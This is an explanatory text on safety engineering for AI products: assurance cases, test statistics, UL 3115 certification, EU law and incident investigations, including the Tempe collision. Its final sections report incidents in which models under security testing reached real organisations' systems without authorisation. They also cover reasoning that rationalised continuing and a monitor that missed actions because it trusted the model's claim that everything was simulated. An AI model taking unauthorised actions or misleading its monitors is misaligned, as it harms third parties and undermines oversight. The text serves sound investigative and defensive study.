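Any change to the product can make part of the analysis out of date. The hospital would have to repeat the relevant parts if it installed a new model, added a telephone line or changed the night rota. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends repeating STPA to assess each new measure, and notes that teams can often reuse much of the earlier work. If the hospital replaced the on-call pharmacist with a regional telephone service, most of the control diagram would stay the same, but the team would need to ask the four questions about the new handover and check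 whether the service can see the patient's medication record.

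## Safety investigation before release

Once a team has analysed a product's hazards, the company has to decide whether the product is safe enough to release despite them. To support that decision, the team specifies the product's version, use and boundary, collects the hazard analysis and turns it into claims. It then gathers evidence for each claim, tests the product and its parts, judges the remaining risk, and sets the conditions for examining the product again. Teams rarely finish these steps without repeating some, because tests often reveal new hazards that they have to analyse.

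### Deciding what to investigate

An investigation's results apply only to the version the team examined. For the invented hospital assistant, that version includes the language model, the system prompt, the classifier and its threshold, and the table of maximum doses. If someone raises the threshold a week after release, patients are using a version that nobody has tested. This is another reason to require notice before the supplier updates the language model.

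The team describes the product's intended use narrowly. Suppose a hospital limits an AI assistant to adult outpatients who ask in English about medicines in their own records. The team can't infer much about children or patients on a ward from evidence about these outpatients.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace many system failures to engineers who drew the boundary too narrowly, considering the machine and its direct users but overlooking the wider organisation and society. They cite an analysis of an AI system for monitoring prescriptions that took a wider view and uncovered social and organisational hazards nobody had recognised. The hospital's hazard analysis already covers the nurses' rota, and it should also include the relatives who type questions on a patient's behalf.

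The team also has to write down what it assumes about everything outside the boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this one of the hardest and most error-prone parts of engineering. For example, the hospital might assume that medication records are never more than a day out of date. If prescriptions from family doctors take a week to arrive, the dose filter and the language model will both use old information.

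### Turning hazards into claims

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The argument is a hierarchy with the most important claim at the top, and each claim rests either on more specific claims below it or directly on evidence.

The hospital's top claim might be that version 1 of the assistant, in its stated use, will harm no more than seven patients a year, five through dangerous answers and two through delay. The hospital chooses these limits before it sees any test results. The case then needs the following claims:

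| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole product | The team has found the serious hazards | Hazard lists from two teams that worked separately |
| AI component | The language model answers at most 12% of dangerous questions dangerously | Tests without the guardrail, graded by pharmacists |
| Patients | At most 20% of dangerous answers lead to harm | Interviews with patients, and pharmacists' estimates |
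| Guardrail | The classifier misses at most 7.5% of dangerous questions | Tests on representative dangerous questions |
| Guardrail | At most 1% of questions reach the model without a score | A list of every channel, and tests with the classifier switched off |
| Guardrail | Someone answers every flagged question in time | The rota, and reply times from rehearsals that include nights |
| Guardrail | Waiting harms at most two patients a year | Follow-up of patients whose questions went to the nurse |
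| Connection | The model does no worse on the questions that the classifier misses | Tests of the whole product |
| After release | Staff will notice when any of these claims stops being true | A monitoring plan, and a trial of it |

The argument has to show that the lower claims really do add up to the top one. With 2,400 dangerous questions a year, the expected number of harms from dangerous answers is at most

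$$2{,}400 \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.075) \times 0.12 \times 0.20 \approx 4.9$$

which is just within the limit of five. If the hospital had allowed the classifier to miss 10% of dangerous questions, the result would have been 6.3, and the top claim would have failed even if every claim below it was true.

The four guardrail claims form a sub-case, a smaller assurance case inside the main one. The guardrail needs its own case because, like the fire suppression system in Bloomfield and Rushby's example, it can fail in its own ways. For instance, a nurse might not answer at night, and evidence about the hospital's language model cannot rule that out.

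The sub-case also has to fit the main case. The calculation above multiplies the classifier's 7.5% by the model's 12%, which assumes that the two fail independently. The teams that tested the classifier and the model might not check this assumption, so it needs a separate claim and someone responsible for it.

People who write an assurance case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be indefeasible, which roughly means that no further information would overturn its conclusion. They want people to test the case by arguing against it. The hospital could ask a pharmacist from outside the project to do this. She might point out that couples often share a phone, so the assistant could check a husband's question against his wife's record.

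### What counts as evidence

Besides test results, Bloomfield and Rushby expect engineers to show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program follows the specification, and that anything else in the program does no unacceptable harm. Their example of such extra content is a software library that engineers install for a few trigonometric functions but that includes many others.

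The hospital can do all this for its dose filter, which is short enough to read line by line. It can't do the last part for the language model, because almost everything the model can do is extra, such as writing poems or giving tax advice. Nobody can go through these abilities one by one to show that each is harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand such models well enough, so the hospital must rely mostly on tests.

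### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the hospital first tries 200 dangerous questions. The classifier misses 12 of them, and the language model, tested without the classifier, answers 20 dangerously. The measured rates of 6% and 10% are both within the claims. But with only 200 questions, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rates are below about 9.6% and 14%, and those rates would allow about seven harms a year from dangerous answers. A test with 1,000 questions and the same measured rates would leave the product unchanged but lower the two limits to about 7.4% and 11.7%, which is enough to support both claims.

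Now suppose a supplier offers a better classifier and claims that it misses fewer than 0.1% of dangerous questions. If its true miss rate were exactly 0.1%, the probability that it would get through $n$ independent demands without a miss would be $0.999^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the hospital needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

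So the classifier has to handle about 3,000 demands without a miss. The number of tests needed after a failure is manageable at this level, although Bloomfield and Rushby call it astronomical. The test plan needs about 4,740 demands if it allows one miss and about 6,290 if it allows two.

The hospital has to choose its test plan in advance. If it plans to test 2,995 demands but extends the test to 4,740 after finding one miss, a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Even a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 demands without a miss.

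Collecting enough questions is difficult. At 200 dangerous questions a month, the hospital would need 15 months of real messages to collect 3,000, and someone would have to find them among 150,000 messages. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the hospital wrote 300 questions and had a language model produce ten versions of each, the classifier might handle all ten versions the same way. The 3,000 questions would then count as only 300 independent tests, enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below about 1%.

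The test questions also have to be representative of real ones. Suppose the new classifier misses 5% of dangerous questions that contain slang but catches all the others, and that a tenth of real dangerous questions contain slang. Its true miss rate is 0.5%, five times the limit. If only 30 of the 3,000 test questions contain slang, it has a 21% chance of passing. If 300 do, its chance of passing is almost zero.

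Even a modest claim such as 1 failure in 1,000 is hard to test, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, partly because whoever judges the results has to be right. In the hospital, pharmacists decide which questions are dangerous. Suppose they correctly label 3,000 questions as dangerous but overlook another 100 that are phrased too vaguely. If the classifier catches all 3,000 but misses 40 of the 100, the test shows no misses, while the true miss rate is 40 in 3,100, or 1.3%.

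### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

To support a claim of fewer than one miss in a million, the hospital would need about 3 million demands, which would take 1,250 years to collect. Aviation is stricter still, requiring failures that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely to be rarer than about one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing a system for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

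The difficulty is that a clean record predicts surprisingly little. If engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $n$ is only about 50%. One way to derive this is to treat every failure probability as equally likely beforehand. After $n$ successes, the probability of $n$ more is

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

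Engineers certify airliners anyway, because they have also examined the design and have reasons to think that it contains few faults or none. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical method that combines this knowledge with testing. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for $n$ hours without failing, it will probably run for another $10n$ hours without failing. A system that has to work for 100,000 hours in its first year then needs only 10,000 hours of tests. Experience from each year supports confidence in the system for the next, when more copies are in use.

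This method exposes the earliest users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this because the risk is tolerable from the start. They agree with a critic, Koopman, that the method is sound only if there are good grounds for the initial confidence. The hospital has such grounds for its dose filter but not for its classifier. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, so a software update can make much of the evidence from earlier use inapplicable.

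### Testing the parts and the whole

Testing the parts separately shows where a problem lies but not how the parts behave together, so the hospital also sends dangerous questions through the complete product. According to the earlier estimates, 6.9% of dangerous questions reach the model and it answers 10% of those dangerously, so 1,000 dangerous questions should produce about seven dangerous answers. If they produce 30, either the model does worse on the questions that the classifier misses, or questions are reaching it by a route that nobody listed.

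The team should also cause failures deliberately during testing. It can switch off the classifier, fill the nurse's queue, or send a flagged question at three in the morning and time the reply. It can also check whether the logs record each question, score and answer. Bloomfield and Rushby count logging among the functions that may be critical, because investigators need the records after a failure.

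### Judging the remaining risk

When the tests are complete, the hospital compares the results with the limits it chose at the start. The larger test supports the limit of five harms from dangerous answers, but it can't support the limit of two harms from delay. The nurse receives 678 questions a month, or 8,136 a year, so the limit allows one harm in about 4,070 questions. To be 95% confident that the rate of harm is within that limit, the hospital would have to follow up about 12,200 patients and find that waiting had harmed none of them. That would take 18 months of normal use, which can't happen before release.

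It could open the assistant to a single clinic with extra nurses on duty, and expand only as the follow-up results arrive. Or it could decide that the evidence from rehearsals is enough and say so in the case. It should not quietly replace the claim with one that is easier to support, such as a limit on the average reply time.

Somebody then has to sign the decision. It helps if this person did not build the product and has the authority to refuse.

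### When to examine the product again

The conditions for re-examination can be events or measurements. The events include every change that requires a new hazard analysis. For a measurement, the hospital might plan for a nurse to read 500 low-scoring questions every month and reopen the case if she finds three or more dangerous ones.

That condition could fail to detect a large rise in the miss rate. At the expected miss rate of 6%, about 12 of the 9,322 questions that the classifier lets through each month are dangerous, so a sample of 500 should contain 0.6 on average. If the miss rate tripled to 18%, the average would rise only to 1.9, and the nurse would find three or more dangerous questions in only about 30% of months. The hospital could give her a larger sample, or have her concentrate on questions that scored just below the threshold. It should also reopen the case after any serious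 incident, regardless of how many dangerous questions she finds.

### UL 3115

A company can also pay an outside organisation to examine its product. UL Solutions (2025), a testing and certification company, published UL 3115, the *Outline of Investigation for Safety of AI-Based Products*, on 31 October 2025 and began offering certification three days later. An outline of investigation is a set of safety criteria that UL Solutions writes for new technologies with no established UL Standard. Products that meet the criteria may carry the UL Mark.

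UL 3115 covers both software and physical products and is meant to be used alongside the standards for each type of product. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* lists customer service applications that use language models as one example, which is fairly close to the hospital assistant. Another example is AI-based safety functions in devices such as circuit breakers, where the AI itself provides the protection.

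The technical criteria cover robustness, reliability, risk management, quality management and AI-based safety functions. The ethical criteria cover fairness, bias and privacy, and the governance criteria cover data collection, documentation and management of the product over its life. UL's service page mentions human control and oversight, and says that assessors may review how a user can override the product, but it doesn't use the word "guardrail".

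An evaluation follows much the same order as the hospital's investigation. UL Solutions and the customer agree on the scope, the intended use and the AI functions, then decide which requirements apply. Assessors review the user interface, the customer's quality and risk management, and the evidence from design and testing. They then report their findings and decide whether to certify the product.

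UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* contrasts product assessment with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A hospital could have excellent policies and still release an unsafe assistant, so determining whether the assistant is safe requires assessing the assistant itself.

### The Qcells evaluation

Qcells, an energy company, makes a system that plans electricity use for data centres. It uses weather forecasts, electricity prices, expected demand and live equipment measurements to produce plans that apply for a limited time. An operator must approve each plan before it affects any equipment. The system records what it recommended, the reasons, and what happened afterwards.

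The operator's approval is the external guardrail here. For example, the system might recommend reducing the cooling for an hour while electricity is expensive. If the demand forecast is too low, the servers could overheat, and the operator is supposed to notice this before approving the recommendation.

UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component* describes four activities:

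1. Assessors compared Qcells' documents with the requirements of UL 3115.
2. They audited the project to confirm that staff worked in the way the documents described.
3. They witnessed demonstrations of the product, including how it behaved when something went wrong. Qcells carried out some of the tests itself.
4. The evaluation included stress tests of the kind that UL 3115 defines.

Throughout, the assessors looked for approval gates, understandable reasons for each recommendation, an audit trail, and a way to undo changes. The component passed, and according to UL Solutions, it was the first energy management system with agentic AI to go through the process.

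The case study shows that an approval gate exists but gives no figures for how well it works. To find out, an evaluator could mix faulty plans in with the normal ones and count how many the operators approve. If the operators rejected 59 faulty plans in a row, the evaluator could be 95% confident that they would approve fewer than 5% of such plans. However, operators who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual.

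Qcells, the customer, also supplied part of the standard used in the evaluation. The case study defines intended behaviour by the system's documented design, Qcells' own risk assessment and the applicable requirements. If Qcells had overlooked a hazard in its risk assessment, the evaluation might not have revealed it.

UL Solutions has given differing accounts of how it carries out such evaluations. In the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview from May, its chief scientist Robert Slone said that it was delivering the services "entirely through document review", with no physical testing. Later in the interview, he said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". The contract terms from February allow for code review and demonstrations, and the Qcells case study describes witnessed demonstrations and stress tests.

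These accounts may be compatible. Slone may have meant that UL Solutions does no laboratory testing of its own, while its customers run tests and its assessors watch them or read the results. The case study does not make clear who ran the stress tests. This matters to a buyer because a company that chooses its own tests can choose ones that its product will pass. UL Solutions gives the company an assessment report with the certificate, so a buyer can ask to see the report and check which tests the assessors watched.

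### What the certificate covers

AI CERTs' *UL 3115* lists three criticisms of the scheme: a single company wrote the criteria, certification checks processes without guaranteeing later performance, and a company that both advises and certifies may have a conflict of interest. The article names no critics and promotes a competing kind of credential, but readers can assess each point from UL's own documents.

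The first criticism is accurate. UL's *Product Glossary* states that outlines of investigation "are not consensus documents", whereas a UL Standard goes through a process that involves the people it affects. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), the company alone decides which requirements apply, and it may write new ones if none exist for a product. Slone replies that an outline can be updated quickly, which is useful in a field that changes as fast as AI, and that something like UL 3115 may eventually become a standard. UL Solutions also says that the outline draws on international standards. Speed is an advantage, but it doesn't give patients or independent engineers a say in the criteria.

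Slone acknowledges that a certificate shows only that one version of a product met the requirements for one use at one point in time, not that the product is free of risk. The certificate lasts three years, with a check every year. The customer has to report any change to the product, and UL Solutions decides whether to assess it again. If the customer doesn't report a change, the certificate becomes invalid. The reporting rule is sensible, but it depends on the customer noticing and reporting changes, including those that a supplier makes.

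The possible conflict of interest is harder to judge. The company sells both AI development advice and certification, and it lists "remediation support" for problems that assessors find as part of the evaluation. It states on its website that it has processes to identify and manage conflicts of interest, and that it can't provide consultancy to certain medical device customers whose products it certifies. Its AI service page describes no similar separation. A customer could avoid the problem by buying advice and certification from different companies.

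Under UL Solutions' contract terms, a certificate for a component does not extend to a larger product that contains it. If the hospital bought a certified classifier, it would still need evidence that the classifier worked with its own routing rule, nurses and language model. The terms also make the customer responsible for the product's design and testing, and limit UL Solutions' liability to the fees the customer paid. The certificate can therefore support one claim in the hospital's assurance case but can't replace the case.

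### When EU law treats a guardrail as a safety component

The law sometimes requires an assessment. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for permitted uses on "high-risk" AI systems, and an AI system can qualify as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product. The original 2024 text defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. That definition would cover almost any AI guardrail against physical harm.

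The EU has since narrowed the definition. The amendment was adopted on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. According to the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the term should cover only AI systems that could adversely affect health, safety or property. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically make a product high-risk.

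Most guardrails against physical harm should still meet the definition. The law firm DLA Piper contrasts AI that optimises a factory's energy use, where a failure may only waste energy, with AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. Similarly, a data centre's planning system would probably fall outside the definition if its errors only raised the electricity bill, but might meet it if they could start a fire.

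A company seems to have a weak case for saying that its guardrail is not a safety component if it would not have released the product without the guardrail. It might argue that users are no worse off when the guardrail fails than they would be using the product without one, but in that case they would not have had the product at all. The hospital's assurance case relies on the classifier to prevent about 45 harms a year, so the hospital could hardly claim that a classifier failure would endanger nobody.

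Under the Act's main rule, an AI guardrail that is a safety component is high-risk only if the product falls under one of the EU product safety laws that the Act lists, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. If the hospital assistant counted as a medical device that needs such an assessment, the assessment would cover the classifier. The dose filter only compares numbers with a table, so it is probably not an AI system under the Act, but the device's assessors would still examine it. A separate rule covers AI safety components in critical infrastructure, and a recital of the Act gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example.

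None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in products covered by EU safety legislation. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit some of these duties because product law already gives equal or better protection, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

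Under the 2026 agreement that SCL describes, AI in machinery has to comply only with the machinery safety rules, with safeguards to keep the level of protection equivalent. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, manufacturers will be able to use AI Act standards to show compliance with the Machinery Regulation until specific standards for machinery arrive.

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has its own definition of a safety component. The component, which can be software, fulfils a safety function, and its maker sells it separately. Its failure endangers people, but the machine can work without it. An external guardrail that a factory buys as an add-on, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near, closely matches this definition. It needs its own assessment, even if the robot already has one.

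An outside body has to carry out that assessment if the guardrail performs its safety function through machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If the manufacturer builds such a guardrail into the machine, the outside body only has to assess the guardrail, not the rest of the machine. It is debatable whether the wording covers a model that its maker trains once and never changes. It clearly excludes a fixed speed limit on the same arm, which the manufacturer can usually assess itself, even if many workers depend on it.

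## Safety investigation after an incident

A safety investigation after an incident tries to find out why a product caused harm, or nearly did, to help prevent similar incidents. A court instead decides who broke a rule and what they owe for it. Both use many of the same facts, but an inquiry into blame can stop once it has found a culprit, and people who fear punishment have a reason to hide what they know.

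The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) therefore keeps its safety investigations separate from decisions about legal liability. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes these investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties". US law also bars people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence.

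### The steps

Suppose that at 21:40 the patient who took her blood thinner twice asks the fictional hospital assistant about her evening tablet. The assistant tells her to take it, and the next day she is in hospital with internal bleeding.

The hospital first has to preserve the evidence. A checklist by AI Investigations (2026) sorts evidence by how soon it will be lost, starting with the working memory of a running program. Suppliers may delete their records within 30 days, so the checklist recommends asking them on the first day to keep everything. The hospital needs the patient's message, the classifier's score and threshold, the model's answer, and the medication record as it stood that evening. It also needs the exact versions of the language model, system prompt and classifier. It can take the assistant offline without losing any of this, but it should not retrain the classifier yet.

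Next, investigators build a timeline from several sources and check that their clocks agree. If the nurse's app runs an hour behind the classifier's log, a reply can appear to come before the question. The timeline should start well before the incident. Two weeks before this one, someone raised the classifier's threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 to shorten the nurse's queue.

The investigators then ask five questions about each protective layer:

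1. Was it present?
2. Was it switched on?
3. Did it receive the information it needed?
4. Did it trigger?
5. Did its action work?

Investigators ask whether each layer was on, whether it had the information it needed, and whether it triggered. The first "no" tells them where to look. If the layer was off, they examine who decided that and why. If it was on but lacked information, the fault lies in its inputs, and if it had the information but did not trigger, the fault lies in its rules or threshold. In this case, the dose filter received the answer but had nothing to block, because one tablet is a normal dose. The classifier received the patient's message and gave it a score of 0.45, just below the new threshold.

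Investigators test an explanation by replaying the incident with one thing changed. With the old threshold, the question would have gone to the nurse, but the rota shows that no nurse was on duty after 21:00. The patient would have waited until morning and might have taken the tablet anyway, so the higher threshold may not fully explain the incident. Restoring the old threshold would correct the fourth answer but would not change the fifth.

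Investigators then examine the organisation. They ask who approved the new threshold, whether anyone repeated the tests, and why the queue was so long that someone wanted to shorten it.

Finally, the investigators make recommendations and check later that people have carried them out. "The pharmacy manager will arrange night cover by 1 March" is easier to check than "Improve night cover". The investigators could, for instance, send ten test questions at night a month after the deadline.

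The hospital should also revise its assurance case, because the investigation disproved the assumption that patients were using the version the hospital had tested. The one miss does not itself disprove the case, which already allows for 144 misses a year, or 6% of 2,400 dangerous questions.

### The AI component in the Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, at about ten in the evening when the car hit her at 63 km/h. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over.

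Investigators first ruled out some causes. They found no mechanical fault in the car, no sign that the operator was tired, and no shortcoming in the emergency response. They then reconstructed the last ten seconds from data Uber supplied and checked the car's recorded movements against data from Volvo's separate recorders.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path |
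|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

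The sensors worked, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept treating a woman who was walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It would have had to infer this from a consistent record of her positions, which it never had.

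At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so and registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then began a one-second delay, which Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms, and did not alert the operator. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown.

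Besides delaying braking, the software limited how quickly it could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with that limit in place, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h or more. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 35 km/h. Removing both restrictions would have made a large difference, compared with a modest one from removing the delay alone.

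The NTSB accepted that a short delay can be reasonable in an experimental system that raises false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. In its view, the danger posed by the system's known limitations depended on the other layers of protection around it.

### The guardrails in the Tempe collision

The five questions give a different answer for almost every layer.

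| Layer | Present? | On? | Had the information? | Triggered? | Worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic braking | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Operator | Yes | Watching her phone | Clear view of the road | Steered 0.02 seconds before impact | No |
| Second operator | No, removed about five months earlier | – | – | – | – |
| Checks of the in-car video | Yes | Rarely | Camera recorded the operator | No sign that anyone had checked her videos | No |

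The Volvo's factory-installed system warned of collisions and braked for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake controller had no way to choose between conflicting commands. These were real problems, but Uber did not replace the lost protection. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, and it left Volvo's braking on while its own system drove.

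Volvo's system was off, so it recorded nothing about the crash. Only a simulation could show what it might have done, so Volvo modelled 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

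Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model of the crash assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 69 km/h, the highest speed at which the pedestrian system was meant to work. But the British research centre Thatcham Research repeated the crash on a test track with the same model of car, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. This makes Volvo's general conclusion credible, though not the exact figure of 17 out of 20.

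Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This is weaker evidence about causes because Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show which changes mattered.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

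Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The safety investigators looked beyond blame and asked why she had been able to watch television at work. People are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. She had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber had installed cameras that could have shown the problem, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. In the months before the crash, their few checks had found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber had also removed the second operator from each car, which let it run more cars.

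When Uber made these decisions, its self-driving division had more than 1,000 people but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its accident record gave little warning. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car, 25 of them from behind, which helps explain why Uber worried about unnecessary braking. But operators often met people crossing away from crosswalks, and these encounters could have revealed the danger before anyone died. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend detecting near misses when a product's failures would be too serious to learn from afterwards.

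The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with the victim's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's own finding about automation. If most people monitoring an automated system would eventually stop paying attention, another operator might well have failed on another night, and the company's decisions explain more of the crash than hers do.

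The NTSB directed most of its recommendations to organisations. It asked Uber to finish introducing a safety management system, Arizona to require a safety plan from anyone who wanted to test, and NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to make developers submit safety assessments, which NHTSA would then evaluate. But the NTSB cannot force anyone to comply. In a December 2019 letter, it asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied after 86. Because a prompt reply doesn't guarantee action, someone has to keep checking whether the recommendations are carried out.

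Uber had already put two people back in each car, added a camera that detects inattention, and removed the braking delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, so this is weak evidence of how the system would perform at 72 km/h, its earlier test speed. Uber expected the safety management system to take four to five years, but it agreed to sell the division in 2020, before that time was up.

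### When models under test reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The tests required the models to break into a practice target. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error in a test environment that an outside partner had built.

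The barrier meant to isolate the tests from the internet did not work. Anthropic had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests, because they would have blocked the exercise. It had no live monitor that stopped a test when a model reached the internet. Once the isolation failed, the only remaining protection was the models' own cautious behaviour. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

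Working isolation would have prevented these incidents, but its failure does not explain why the models acted as they did. Another incident suggests that the behaviour did not depend on the configuration error. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, had taken unauthorised actions in a test where internet access was intended, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

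The right remedy depends on why the model behaved as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code used to monitor it. A simple filter that holds destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way round the filter.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models seemed to have believed that everything they reached was simulated, because they wrote this in the reasoning they produce before acting. In September Anthropic withdrew that claim and conceded that it should not have relied on the models' own accounts. The Tempe investigators had been more cautious and checked the operator's account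 of the tablet against the data.

To test Mythos 5's account, researchers showed pieces of the evidence one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning. It is less certain whether the model in some sense knew better, because the methods for examining its internal state gave only weak evidence.

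The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents with one thing changed, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 had lacked information about permission. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to act. It acted against the target in 69% of unchanged replays, and in 67% when the researchers added evidence that the company was real. Adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered the figure to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero.

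These figures can also answer a question about the incident itself. Out of 100 runs, 69 would go wrong without the notice and 23 with it. So the notice must have prevented at least 46 of the 69, and there is at least a two-in-three chance that it would have prevented any particular one:

$$\frac{0.69 - 0.23}{0.69} \approx 0.67$$

This assumes the replays resemble the original situation. They started partway through, after the model had spent hours on the task, and the researchers had to imitate some of the outside systems' responses.

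Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder to stay within the task's limits made it stop in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in 40% when it came three steps earlier. A safety instruction at the start of a long task may therefore lose much of its effect by the time the model needs it.

### Testing guardrails against a past incident

Anthropic also ran records of the three incidents it had studied in depth through guardrails that had not been in use at the time.

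| Guardrail | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against hacking | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Check on each proposed action | Would have denied 66% of actions | 7% | 55% |
| Monitor that reads records afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it |

The result in the first row is weaker than it looks. The classifiers triggered on the test's instructions, before the model had acted, and also flagged many actions aimed at the practice target. They would have stopped the permitted exercise along with the unauthorised access, which is why testers turn them off.

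The last row shows a common-cause failure. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the claim in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers gave it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, the reasoning helped detection. The monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written that it was causing harm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, but this would produce more false alarms.

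Anthropic's search for causes in training led to its own choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one had been trained on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for giving up. The company released the other, which staff found more usable, after safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it found no single root cause. Like Uber when it removed the second operator, Anthropic gave up a safeguard for a practical benefit without good evidence that the safeguard was unnecessary.

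### Who should investigate

A developer can investigate its own product faster and in more depth than anyone else. Anthropic could rerun its models, examine their internal states and search their training data, and it published findings that embarrassed it. But it also chose which questions to investigate, and most of the September assessment is about the models. Much less of it covers how the company and its partner had come to rely on isolation that nobody had checked properly. Other AI models graded many of the results, and staff could not verify every grade.

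Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, also missed an incident. This fourth case came to light only when staff were collecting records for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

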